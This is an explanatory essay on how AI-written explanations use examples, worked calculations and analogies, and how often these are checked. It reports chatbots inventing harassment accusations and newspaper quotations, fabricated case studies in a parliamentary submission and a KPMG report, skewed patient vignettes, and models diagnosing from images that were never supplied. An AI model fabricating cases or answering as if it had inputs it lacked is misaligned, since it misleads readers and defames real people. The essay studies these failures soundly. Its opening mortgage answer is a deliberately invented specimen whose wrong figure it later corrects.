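# Examples and Analogies in AI Explanations, and Whether Anyone Checks Them

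## What examples, worked cases and analogies do in an explanation

When someone asks a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, how a vaccine works or whether to fix an interest rate, the reply usually mixes general statements with illustrations. An *illustration* is an example, invented case, calculation or comparison that explains or supports a general claim. Illustrations make a point easier to grasp, but they also add claims of their own, which can be false or misleading even when the general point is sound. Readers, professional fact-checkers and checking software all look for errors in AI-written text, but how closely they check the illustrations depends on the kind of illustration and on who is checking.

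In AI research, "explanation" can also mean an account of how a model arrived at a particular output. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's own prose cannot provide such an account, because the model is only predicting more text, without access to the process that produced the earlier output. By contrast, explanations of mortgages or vaccines are about the world, so anyone with the relevant facts can check them.

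### A specimen answer and its parts

The following answer is an invention, built to contain one of everything. No model produced it, and nobody should take mortgage advice from it.

> Overpaying your mortgage cuts the interest you pay. For example, a couple in Leeds overpaid every month and cleared theirs in nine years. If you owe £200,000 at 5% over 25 years, paying an extra £100 a month would save you £30,000 in interest. A mortgage is like a leaking pipe, because the longer you leave it, the more you lose.

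The opening sentence is the general claim, and the rest illustrates it. The couple in Leeds is a *real example*, meaning a case presented as having happened or as existing. If no such couple exists, it is still a real example, but a false one. A *hypothetical case* is presented as invented, usually with "suppose" or "imagine" in front of it, like the borrower who owes £200,000. The sentence about the borrower also contains a *worked case*, a procedure carried out on particular inputs, such as a calculation or a piece of code. The inputs are the loan, the rate, the term and the overpayment, and the result is £30,000. Because the case is hypothetical, the borrower doesn't have to exist, but the £30,000 still has to be correct.

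The pipe is an *analogy*, a comparison that explains an unfamiliar thing (the target, here the mortgage) through a familiar one (the source, here the pipe). Every analogy relies on a *mapping*, the list of which parts of the source correspond to which parts of the target. The specimen gives one of these correspondences, delay and loss, and the reader has to work out the rest.

The distinction between reported and invented cases is old. According to *Example*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation hosted by the CNRS, the French national research organisation, Aristotle's *Rhetoric* divides examples into past facts and inventions. The inventions include fables and parallels, such as Socrates' remark that nobody would choose a ship's helmsman by lot, so nobody should choose magistrates that way. A modern reader would call the helmsman parallel an analogy, and there are good reasons, given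 below, to put analogies in a separate class.

Besides the general claim and the illustration, an explanation has a *support link*, the usually unstated claim that the example really does illustrate or support the general statement. In the specimen, the words "for example" express this link for the couple in Leeds. Landolsi (2015), in *Les valeurs argumentatives des séquences-exemples introduites par le marqueur par exemple*, studied the French equivalent in some 4.6 million words of parliamentary debate, scholarship and fiction, and offers a test of what a listener can deny. A listener can sensibly reply "it is not true that Y is an example of X", but not "it is not true that you are giving Y as an example", since the speaker has just visibly done so. One writer in the corpus warns against handing private firms services that are too delicate, "the police, justice, for example". An objector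 could answer that the police and justice are not too delicate, which would dispute the link rather than any fact about a particular police force.

Whether an example is true is a separate question from whether it supports the claim it illustrates. The political scientist John Dryzek (2024) discusses two cases that show this in *For Example*. Robert Axelrod's well-known argument is that cooperation spreads among self-interested people who play "tit for tat", returning cooperation for cooperation and betrayal for betrayal. He illustrates it with the United States Senate, which did perhaps grow less treacherous over the decades, but nobody in the example explicitly adopts tit for tat. The history may therefore be accurate without supporting his argument. In Garrett Hardin's example, villagers who share a pasture each add one more cow until the herd ruins it. The story fits Hardin's thesis perfectly,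 but Dryzek notes that there is no documented case of real villagers with a commons doing this; they found ways to regulate access. Hardin's article has nonetheless been cited more than 56,000 times.

### Evidence, clarification and instruction

Writers differ on how many uses an example has. Dryzek lists six, from clarifying a point to helping an author think one through. Three jobs matter for checking, because an illustration must meet different requirements for each.

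An illustration can give *evidence*, meaning a reason to believe the general claim, but only if it is true. A single verified case proves only that the thing can happen. To support a broader claim, the case has to be typical in the relevant respect. CNRS gives the example that anyone can learn how many wings a bird has by looking at any bird, but can learn very little about the average pigeon's weight from one pigeon that weighs 322 grams. People often do not know beforehand whether a feature is uniform, like the number of wings, or variable, like weight. The palaeontologist Marcellin Boule described Neanderthals as stooped and shuffling on the basis of a real Neanderthal skeleton from La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France, but arthritis had deformed it. His description shaped popular ideas for more than thirty years.

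An illustration can instead *clarify*, by showing the reader what the claim means. Such an illustration often doesn't need to be true. Dryzek accepts a fictional example when the aim is only to make an abstract point understandable or memorable, and cites the jury in the film *Twelve Angry Men* to show how people with differing viewpoints can solve a problem together. But the example must fit, meaning that it contains the point it is supposed to clarify. An analogy fits if its mapping is sound, and a comparison can feel right even when its mapping is poor. *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026), which has language models generate analogies for teaching, therefore scores whether a pairing makes intuitive sense separately from whether its mapping is sound.

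The remaining job is to *teach a procedure*, so that readers can carry it out on their own inputs. (Dryzek's "didactic" function is different, because it teaches readers a fact they did not know.) The *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, a Roman handbook of public speaking, prefers made-up examples of its rules to ones borrowed from great writers. *The New Rhetoric* (1958), by the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, reports the reasoning that an invented case is closer to the rule than an observed one, and better shows both what the rule consists of and that someone who follows it can succeed. It also cautions that this guarantee is partly illusory, because whoever invents the case may be imitating an admired model instead of applying the rule. The caution applies directly to machine-written calculations, since a worked case can have plausible inputs and a plausible result without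 anyone having calculated anything. An example that teaches a procedure needs little more than correct steps, and the borrower in it need not exist. The specimen answer does not show its steps.

An illustration's type does not determine what it does for a reader. The £30,000 figure might persuade one reader that overpaying is worthwhile, show another how much "cuts the interest" means in pounds, and leave a third trying to redo the sum for a smaller loan.

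### When clarification works as evidence

*The New Rhetoric* still gives the most useful account of the difference between proving and clarifying. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca use "example" for a particular case that establishes a rule, and "illustration" for one that strengthens adherence to a rule the audience already accepts. (Their "illustration" is narrower than the general term defined above, which covers both.) Belief in the rule rests on the example but not on the illustration, so "while an example must be beyond question, an illustration need not be". An example needs the status of a fact, at least provisionally, and a speaker should cut any detail that might distract from it. An illustration should strike the imagination, and may need a lot of vivid detail to do so.

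Examples and illustrations also fail differently. If the audience rejects an example, its belief in the thesis weakens considerably, because by choosing that example the speaker has in effect admitted what the thesis rests on. A poor illustration embarrasses the speaker but does not weaken the rule. Analogies such as the helmsman belong in a separate class because they carry a structure over from another sphere, whereas an illustration is a particular case of the rule. The couple in Leeds, if they exist, have a mortgage, but a pipe is not a mortgage of any kind, so it cannot be an instance of the general claim.

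Whether a case is an example in this strict sense or an illustration depends on whether the audience already accepts the rule. A mortgage adviser who reads the specimen answer already knows that overpaying reduces interest, so for the adviser the couple in Leeds only illustrate the rule. For a first-time buyer who had never thought about it, the same couple may be the first reason to believe that overpaying achieves anything. People mostly ask for explanations of things they do not yet know, so a case meant to clarify a rule is likely to reach readers who have no other reason to accept it.

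Wording and order help to hide this. Aristotle thought that a speaker who puts examples before the rule needs many of them, but a speaker who puts them after it needs only one, just as one good witness is enough. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca deny that order decides whether a case serves as proof or clarification, but they agree that it influences the audience, and that hearers demand more of a case they take as proof. An answer that states its claim and then says "for example" looks like clarification, so it invites less scrutiny, however the reader then uses the example.

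Scholman and Demberg (2017), in *Examples and Specifications that Prove a Point*, found that trained annotators often disagree over whether an example in a text elaborates on a statement or argues for it. When they showed such passages to ordinary readers, the results indicated that one example can do both. This is evidence against blaming the disagreement on careless annotation, since there may be no single right label.

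A writer can also move from example to illustration within a single list, and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca remark in *The New Rhetoric* that this often happens "almost imperceptibly". They analyse a passage in which Descartes argues that things made by one person are better than things made by several. He begins with buildings and cities, where his readers would have agreed, and ends with the claim that one sensible person's reasoning comes nearer the truth than the knowledge in books, which they would not have accepted on its own. Their agreement on the earlier cases makes the later ones easier to accept. In the specimen answer, a precise-looking sum may likewise make the couple more believable, or the couple may make the sum look like ordinary experience.

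Northern Arizona University's logic course page *Illustration and Examples* tells students to diagram an example as a premise if it proves a statement, but lets them strike it out as background if it only illustrates one. This is sensible advice for mapping an argument, but risky for checking a text, because the example they strike out may be the one that convinced the reader.

### What could be wrong, and who might notice

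Each part of the mortgage answer is open to doubts of its own.

- *The general claim.* It may hold for most loans and fail for some, for instance where the lender charges a fee for early repayment. It may also be true and still poor guidance, if the reader has a better use for the money.
- *The couple in Leeds.* They may not exist. They may exist and have taken eleven years. Perhaps they had a small loan, or an inheritance, and the monthly overpayments had little to do with it. They may be exactly as described and very unusual. Nor does the sentence mention interest: it says that they finished early, and the reader has to supply the step from finishing early to paying less. A reader may also come away thinking that nine years is a normal result.
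- *The calculation.* The arithmetic may be wrong. It may be right only on assumptions the answer leaves out, such as a rate that stays at 5% for the whole term, or a lender that credits each overpayment at once. The loan may be unlike the reader's. Someone may infer that £200 a month would save £60,000.
- *The leaking pipe.* The mapping is unclear. The water could be interest or money in general, and the repair could be overpaying a little or clearing the whole debt. A neglected leak tends to get worse, and the answer leaves open whether a mortgage does. Nothing in the text states that interest is pure waste, or that a sensible person repairs the leak before spending on anything else, but a reader could take both from the comparison.

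These doubts concern truth, typicality, the link between an example and the claim it supports, and inferences that the text invites without stating. The first three have close counterparts in the theory of argument. *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019) reproduces a scheme from Douglas Walton and colleagues for arguments from example, in which one individual has properties F and G, and the speaker concludes that things with F generally have G. In the sample argument, F is overpaying and G is saving interest. The scheme comes with five critical questions: whether the premise is true, whether the case supports the generalisation, whether it is typical, how strong the generalisation is, and whether special circumstances limit how far the case generalises. Because the scheme was never meant for analogies, none of these questions covers what a reader might infer about a loan from a comparison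 with a pipe.

Calling an illustration "unchecked" is incomplete without saying who hasn't checked it and what they haven't checked. A reader might redo the sum without wondering about the couple. A journalist might call the couple and confirm the nine years, but not ask how many other borrowers manage it. Software that turns a text into a list of statements to verify might look up the couple but leave out the pipe analogy. A person or model grading the answer for quality might reward all the illustrations for being vivid.

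A direct claim such as "Overpaying your mortgage cuts the interest you pay" can be true or false, but it is not a case drawn from a larger group, so it has no typicality to check. An illustration could therefore get as much truth-checking as the claim beside it and still not be checked for qualities that only illustrations have, such as typicality. Some gaps in checking are harmless. Nobody needs to establish that the borrower with £200,000 exists, but the £30,000 does need checking.

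## How language models produce illustrations and what goes wrong

A language model writes an answer one word or piece of a word at a time, using probabilities learned in training for what comes next. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who first walked on the Moon. A model answers "Neil Armstrong" because sentences like that usually continue that way in its training data, and it consults no record of the Moon landings. It learns many facts this way, along with the usual forms of explanation, but the paper argues that it does not test its answers against reality unless another system does so for it. The argument is philosophical, and some researchers think that models develop an internal picture of the world and can reason within it. The disagreement matters less for illustrations, because even a model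 with a very good picture of the world may describe a couple in Leeds who paid off their mortgage in nine years without knowing of any such couple.

Choosing likely continuations works better for general statements than for examples. The claim that overpaying a mortgage saves interest appears in many texts in slightly different words, so the most likely continuation is usually true. A particular borrower may appear in one text or none. But examples have a recognisable form, which calls for details such as a name, a town, a date and a sum of money. A model can take these from a real case if it has retained one, but if it hasn't, it can still put in a likely name and year, and the sentence will read the same.

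More details also mean more chances for error. If an example has seven details and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven will be right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). This estimate is too low for famous cases, because a text that gives the name generally gives the date as well, so the details aren't independent. Obscure cases benefit less from this, and a model asked for several examples can soon run out of famous ones.

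### Invented cases presented as real

In 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools and added, "please include at least five examples, together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles." The fourth example, described in Turley (2023), named Jonathan Turley, a professor at George Washington University. According to ChatGPT, he taught at Georgetown University, and a former student had accused him of making sexual comments and trying to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska. The entry quoted a *Washington Post* article of 21 March 2018.

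Turley had never taught at Georgetown or taken students on a trip, and nobody had accused him of harassment. The newspaper had published no such article. In the same answer, ChatGPT appears to have invented accusations against two other law professors.

Volokh had asked for a quotation and a newspaper, so ChatGPT supplied both. A reader would normally take a dated quotation as a sign that somebody had looked the case up, but this one showed only that Volokh had asked for it. The general claim gave readers no reason for suspicion either, because law schools could well have had a harassment problem whether or not Turley was part of it.

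Turley suggests that political bias in AI systems might cause such errors, but concedes that it may not explain this one. The form of the request seems enough to explain this error and those about the other two professors. The College Fix's *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct* reports that the outlet asked ChatGPT the same question and received five accusations against professors, all supposedly from real newspapers. ChatGPT later began returning an error message when users asked about Turley by name, according to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*. If that was a deliberate block, it protects Turley but doesn't stop ChatGPT from making up accusations against other professors.

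Leading questions can have a similar effect. According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, someone asked Google's Gemma model whether the senator had been accused of rape. She never had been, but Gemma invented an accusation, attached it to an election campaign in the wrong year, and supplied links to error pages and unrelated articles.

Later in 2023, invented examples reached the Australian parliament. A group of accounting academics sent a committee case studies of wrongdoing by the big four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, KPMG, EY and PwC), whose conduct it was examining. One of the academics, James Guthrie of Macquarie University, had used Google's Bard chatbot to find the cases. Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* describes the errors. According to the case studies, Deloitte had taken part in a "NAB financial planning scandal", which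 never happened, and had audited the café chain Patisserie Valerie, which it never did. The liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed construction firm, were supposedly suing Deloitte, but Deloitte had been Probuild's administrator, not its auditor, and faced no such lawsuit. KPMG had supposedly lost several partners over wage theft at the 7-Eleven chain and audited the Commonwealth Bank during another scandal, but it had no part in either affair.

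The invented cases pair a large accounting firm with a large corporate failure, as a reader of the financial press would expect, and the Probuild case starts from a real connection. This makes them hard to catch by asking whether they sound right, and they got past academics who knew the industry.

Guthrie took responsibility and wrote that he now realised AI can produce "authoritative-sounding output that can be incorrect, incomplete or biased". Parliamentary privilege protects submissions from defamation suits, so the firms wrote to the committee instead. The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists two submissions, each with a replacement version. All four firms responded to one, and KPMG, EY and PwC also responded to the other.

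Two years later KPMG published false case studies of its own. Its October 2025 report on customer service and "agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) described companies using the technology in different countries, with 45 citations. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five of the citations accurately identify a real source, and about half of the cited claims are fake or misattributed. GPTZero matched 33 citations to a likely source. By a count of its verdicts, 12 of those sources supported the case study, 7 supported part of it and 14 did not. A citation for the East Japan Railway Company's AI agents led to a press release from 2019, years before such agents were on sale. Another source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, used "agents" to mean people.

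GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection software, infers from the pattern of errors in KPMG's report that the firm used AI. It suspects the errors came from a tool "over-complying" with a request to find examples. There is stronger evidence for the errors themselves. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the *Financial Times* verified them, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what the report claimed about them. A KPMG spokesperson quoted in Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI* said the firm expects its staff to validate content and verify sources.

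If GPTZero is right about the cause, the failure has changed since 2023. The article about Turley did not exist, whereas most of KPMG's sources apparently exist but many don't support the case they are cited for. A tool that can search the web has less need to make up an event, but if it is instructed to find agentic AI in Austria, it may cite a press release about an Austrian energy company investing in a Swedish start-up. A reader who only confirms that the source exists will miss that it doesn't support the claim. These incidents don't show how often such errors occur. The false cases in each of them named real people or companies, who could deny the story once they heard of it, but nobody would be in a position to deny a story about an invented couple in Leeds.

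### Skewed selection

A hypothetical case can mislead about the *base rate*, meaning how common something is in the group the example comes from, even though it can't be false in the way the Alaska trip was. Medical students learn partly from vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) tested the vignettes that GPT-4 writes. For each of 18 diagnoses, they ran ten wordings of the request 100 times each, then compared the race and gender of the resulting 1,000 imaginary patients with published American figures.

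Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black people and in women. In 1,000 vignettes of the disease, GPT-4 described a Black patient 966 times and a Black woman 810 times. Women made up 97% of the patients in its rheumatoid arthritis vignettes and 96% in its multiple sclerosis vignettes, counting only vignettes that specified a gender. Hispanic and Asian patients generally appeared too rarely, except in vignettes of hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they appeared too often.

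Each of these patients is plausible, but the set as a whole can be badly wrong. If 60% of the people with some disease are women, a writer who always describes the most typical patient will describe a woman every time. The typical patient may even be the best choice for a reader who wants just one example. It becomes a problem when a medical school generates a hundred cases, or when many students each ask for one and all get the same impression of who gets the disease. Zack and colleagues think a clinician who sees only individual cases might not notice the bias.

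GPT-4 was also considerably more likely to describe a man than a woman with colon cancer or COVID-19, which affect both sexes at similar rates. A preference for the typical patient does not explain this, because there was no real majority to exaggerate. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in heart disease and related conditions. Men make up about half of real heart failure patients but were 90% of those GPT-4 described. For high blood pressure, the figures were 49% and 88%. Krieger and colleagues suggest the training data as a possible source, because women have historically been under-represented in the cardiovascular literature.

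GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o over-represented men in 11, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, by an average of 17. This is some progress, but 93% of GPT-4o's heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% of real patients.

Models that reason at length before answering might do better, since they can consider who actually gets a disease. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the GPT-4 study with two such models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They generated 36,000 vignettes and counted a disease as misrepresented if any group's share was off by more than 20 percentage points.

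| Model | Diseases misrepresented by race | Diseases misrepresented by gender | Median over-representation of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

The GPT-4 row comes from the published results of Zack and colleagues, not from a new run with identical prompts, so small differences mean little. There is no sign of improvement on race. Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 of the vignettes. The model would write that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group and pick a patient to match, without citing any proportion. They suggest that the extra reasoning may strengthen a stereotype by stating it explicitly, though 20 vignettes are too few to establish this.

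Instructions do not reliably fix the problem. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group, the results hardly changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it produced too many women and too many Black patients for every disease, regardless of the real figures. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, instructed five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign race according to the real distribution. The outputs of all five still differed significantly from that distribution for all ten diseases tested.

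One reason to expect this is that a model writing one patient per request has no access to the patients it wrote before. To match a 60–40 split, it would have to choose each patient's sex at random with the right probability, and the phrase "more common in women" does not help it do that. Docking and colleagues propose showing the model its earlier cases, which would at least let it balance new cases against them, but they did not test the idea.

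More recent models have a related problem when they play patients instead of describing them. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) collected 28,800 simulated mental health responses from four inexpensive models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7. It reports that the responses did not resemble the epidemiology of any real population, and that the models systematically overestimated in every group that had a benchmark. The study used a different task from the vignettes, so it cannot show a trend, but it gives no reason to think the failure has gone away.

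### Faulty analogies

Someone who understands the target concept has to check whether an analogy's mapping holds, because an analogy doesn't describe an event that can be looked up. Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, did this for ten concepts from Chinese high school textbooks, five in physics and five in biology. They gave GPT-4o the textbook passage and some principles for good analogies, and had it write three analogies for each concept. Three of the researchers then marked the errors independently, with high agreement.

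Of the 30 analogies, 16 were correct. In 27% of them the familiar objects behaved in ways that broke physical laws or common sense. Another kind of error, in 23%, was a comparison that misrepresented the concept, and in a further 23% an object changed its role partway through. One analogy contradicted itself. (The percentages add up to more than the share of faulty analogies because some had several faults.)

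The researchers then wrote four new principles aimed at these errors and tried again. Accuracy was still 16 out of 30, and the share of analogies with impossible objects rose slightly. Next they let GPT-4o choose the best of its three attempts for each concept, which raised accuracy to 60%, or six out of ten. Picking at random would have given between five and six on average, so the result is no real evidence that the model could recognise its better analogies.

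The subject made a bigger difference. All five of the chosen biology analogies were correct and vivid. In physics, three were wrong, one was correct but relied on imaginary objects, and one was an example rather than an analogy (which is presumably why the score is six and not seven). A physics teacher in the study explained that a chain reaction has a good everyday counterpart in falling dominoes, but the conversion of mass into energy has none, and that errors appear when an analogy tries to cover every feature of the concept. This is another form of the law professors' problem. GPT-4o is asked for an analogy, and produces one, whether or not a good one exists.

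Shao and colleagues tested whether the analogies helped 49 students answer questions on four concepts they had not yet studied. Of the 44 students whose tests were usable, half had only the textbook explanations and half also had GPT-4o's analogies, one of which was wrong. The analogy group did better on the biology questions (p = 0.042) but not on the physics questions. The biology result is suggestive at best, because the study made many comparisons and each group had only 22 students.

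The analogy for nuclear fission and fusion was wrong, and the analogy group did no better on any of the five questions about that concept, although some students noticed the fault. More surprisingly, a correct analogy for the immune response also did damage. It covered the release of antibodies by plasma cells but not which cells recognise the invader. On the question about recognition, the share of correct answers was 27 percentage points lower in the analogy group, and some of those students apparently believed that plasma cells recognise the invader. Two students gave an account that may explain this. They read the analogy first, answered the question, and did not go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear.

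Analogies also raised students' confidence in both subjects, but confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. For wave-particle duality, the analogy group was significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. This is risky for someone studying alone, and Shao and colleagues conclude that such analogies are not yet suitable for unsupervised learning.

Teachers got more out of generated analogies, mainly by discarding many of them. In a one-week trial, two teachers received 13 analogies, used six and altered three of those. The biology teacher rejected a comparison between catalysis and a high-speed lift because lifts carry things and the class was also learning about transport proteins. The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework than the class without. Both teachers thought the analogies had helped, but each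 taught a class with analogies and one without, and knew which was which, so their reports are weak evidence of a learning gain. The reports are better evidence that a subject expert can quickly spot a misleading comparison.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 53% should not be applied to the models of 2026. Newer models very probably make fewer mistakes about physical objects. Better knowledge of physics alone would not show whether they are also more willing to state that a concept has no good everyday counterpart.

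### Wrong worked cases

The mortgage answer at the start has a borrower who owes £200,000 at 5% over 25 years and saves £30,000 in interest by paying an extra £100 a month. Its figure is wrong. For a loan L at a monthly rate r over n months, the standard monthly payment is

L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With L = 200,000, r = 0.05/12 and n = 300, the monthly payment is about £1,169 and the total interest is about £150,750. Raising the payment to £1,269 clears the loan in roughly 257 months and reduces the interest to about £126,250, a saving of about £24,500.

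The wrong figure, £30,000, is what the overpayments themselves would add up to over the full term, at £100 a month for 300 months. A reader has little reason to doubt it, because it has the right size and units and comes from the numbers in the question. Readers can't safely scale up the correct figure, £24,500, either. An extra £200 a month would save about £41,800, not twice £24,500, because a loan that ends sooner leaves fewer months in which to save.

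Current models can do this sum, and many can run a program to do it. But a model may write a plausible total without doing either. Floridi and colleagues note that asking a model to think step by step improves its accuracy on problems with several steps. A worked example that shows its steps is therefore probably more reliable than a total given alone, and it is certainly easier to check.

The error rate for worked cases is harder to estimate than the rates of the other failures. Scores on mathematics tests are a poor guide because a test sets the problem and the answer is the whole point, whereas in an explanation the model picks the inputs and the total is a minor detail. These differences could raise the error rate, or lower it if the model picks easy numbers. A fair estimate would require taking a sample of ordinary explanations that contain calculations and redoing each calculation on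 its stated assumptions. Code is easier to test because anyone can run it. Running it will reveal a crash or a wrong total, but a program can work perfectly and still fail to illustrate the intended point.

This failure has been measured in an extreme form, in which a model carries out a procedure on an input that does not exist. *Hearsay* (2026) tested three models on requests to diagnose a patient from a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a picture of a skin condition when no image was provided, using 36 combinations of image type and patient description. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses in all 36 combinations, though not on every attempt. For X-rays, it did so in 64% of attempts when the prompt described the patient as Black and 55% when it described the patient as white. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in most combinations and invented diagnoses in six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is about the same age as GPT-5.4,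 almost never invented one.

Claude's exceptions show that a small change to the prompt can trigger the failure. Claude never gave a diagnosis from the missing skin picture when the prompt didn't describe the patient, but it did so 94% of the time when the prompt described a 65-year-old white man. GPT-5.4's inventions also varied with the patient's description. When it named a disease from a non-existent brain scan, it chose multiple sclerosis for 77% of the young women and meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, for 98% of the older women.

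## How strongly examples persuade

A false or unrepresentative example does harm only if it changes what somebody believes. For decades, communication researchers have studied how much examples persuade, nearly always using human-written texts. In the usual experiment, participants read one of two randomly assigned versions of a message and then report their attitudes or intentions. One version might tell a patient's story and the other give a survival rate. A meta-analysis pools the results of many such experiments.

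These studies report effect size in one of two ways. The standardised mean difference, *d*, is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and is about half of *d* when effects are small. If *d* is 0.2 and you pick one reader at random from each group, the reader of the more persuasive version will hold the stronger view about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the versions were equally persuasive.

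### Messages with and without a case

Communication researchers call a single case in a message an *exemplar*. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Bigsby and Bigman found that messages with exemplars persuaded people more than messages with base rates or no exemplar. The effect was 0.26, from 26 comparisons with 5,480 participants. They don't name the statistic in the abstract. If it is a *d*, a reader who saw an exemplar would be more persuaded than one who didn't about 57 times in 100, and if it is an *r*, about 65 times.

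The smaller reading, *d* = 0.26, fits related research better. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 choices that a persuasive writer faces, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The data came from 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants, and the median effect was *r* = 0.10. An *r* of 0.26 would mean that exemplars have a larger effect than 29 of the 30 choices, whereas a *d* of 0.26 is an *r* of about 0.13, slightly above the median. *Sixty years of quantitative communication research summarized*, which covers 149 meta-analyses, reports a higher average of *r* = 0.21, but it includes every kind of communication research, so the 30 writing choices are the fairer comparison.

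Several of those choices concern illustrations or the alternatives to them:

| Choice | Comparisons | Participants | Average *r* | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical rather than narrative evidence | 16 | 1,836 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Identifiable rather than anonymous victim | 41 | 15,967 | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
| Narrative rather than non-narrative message | 34 | 9,330 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
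| Metaphorical rather than literal language | 91 | 34,783 | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.25 |
| Vivid rather than pallid message | 37 | 4,468 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 13 | 1,684 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More rather than less evidence | 31 | 4,697 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

The last column is the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in the next similar study will probably fall. The more familiar confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average. Stories have a small advantage on average, and that average is quite well established, but a writer who swaps an ordinary message for a story could easily end up with a less persuasive text. The prediction intervals for 28 of the 30 choices include zero. One of the two exceptions is the amount of evidence, where more is reliably better.

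O'Keefe and Hoeken warn against reading small effects as proof that messages don't persuade, because the effect sizes measure the difference between two versions of a message. A reader may completely believe an explanation that they would have believed almost as readily without the example. This is mildly reassuring for the general claim in an explanation. If a model invents a couple in Leeds to support the true statement that overpaying a mortgage saves interest, the example may add little to the reader's existing belief in that statement.

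It is less reassuring about what the reader learns from the couple. Persuasion experiments mostly measure whether people come to favour what the message recommends, but a reader whose attitude doesn't change could still come to think that nine years is a normal time to clear a mortgage. Research on single cases in the news suggests that they change people's estimates of how common something is, or of what the public thinks, more than they change people's own opinions. This pattern is less certain once the analysis accounts for studies that take several measurements from the same participants. If it holds, the average effects in the table understate this risk from skewed examples.

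The evidence also covers some types of illustration better than others. Most of it concerns cases presented as real, such as patients, victims and satisfied customers. The 30 choices do not include whether to add a worked calculation, or whether to label a case as hypothetical rather than present it as fact. The metaphor result is the closest available for analogies, but a metaphor may be a single word, with no mapping for the reader to follow.

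### Stories against statistics

Researchers have long disagreed about whether anecdotes persuade more than statistics. Allen and Preiss (1997) pooled 15 investigations and found statistics more persuasive (*r* = 0.101). O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed the effects from that meta-analysis and got the 0.04 in the table, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The range around it is wide in both directions, so statistics may be clearly more persuasive than anecdotes in some experiments and clearly less persuasive in others.

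*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 61 papers, offers an explanation for the split. It found that anecdotes are more persuasive than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, for instance because the threat is severe, the issue concerns health or the outcome affects them personally, and that statistics are more persuasive when engagement is low. A result near zero could therefore be the average of two opposing effects.

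This matters for chatbots because people ask them about their own lives. Someone who has just received a diagnosis and asks a model what to expect meets all three conditions that favour anecdotes, while a student who asks how inflation works probably meets none. The mortgage question is harder to classify, since the money is the reader's own but nobody's health is at stake. If Freling and colleagues are right, an unrepresentative case will do the most damage in medical answers, where GPT-4 and later models have produced badly skewed sets of patients.

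It seems reasonable to expect anecdotes to do better on average in emotional matters, but not to predict how a particular anecdote will do. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for conditions under which their 30 choices had larger or steadier effects, and mostly found none. Of 93 averages that held under one specified condition, 90 still had prediction intervals that included zero. In the most favourable cases, adding a condition typically raised the effect from about 0.11 to 0.17. However, they didn't directly test emotional engagement, and their data on anecdotes and statistics came from a much older and smaller set of experiments than the 61 papers.

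Longer stories may persuade in a different way. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) describes the leading theory. People who notice that a text is trying to persuade them tend to think of counterarguments, but a reader absorbed in a plot or attached to a character may not notice the attempt, or may not want to interrupt the story to argue with it. This absorption, called *transportation*, helped to explain the immediate effects in the paper's meta-analysis.

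If the theory is right, readers scrutinize stories less than direct argument as they read, which is close to the suspicion about illustrations in general. But a story in this research has characters, a conflict and a resolution. "A couple in Leeds overpaid every month and cleared theirs in nine years" has hardly any of that, and readers are unlikely to become absorbed in it. The theory fits a chatbot's long account of one patient's recovery much better than a one-line example.

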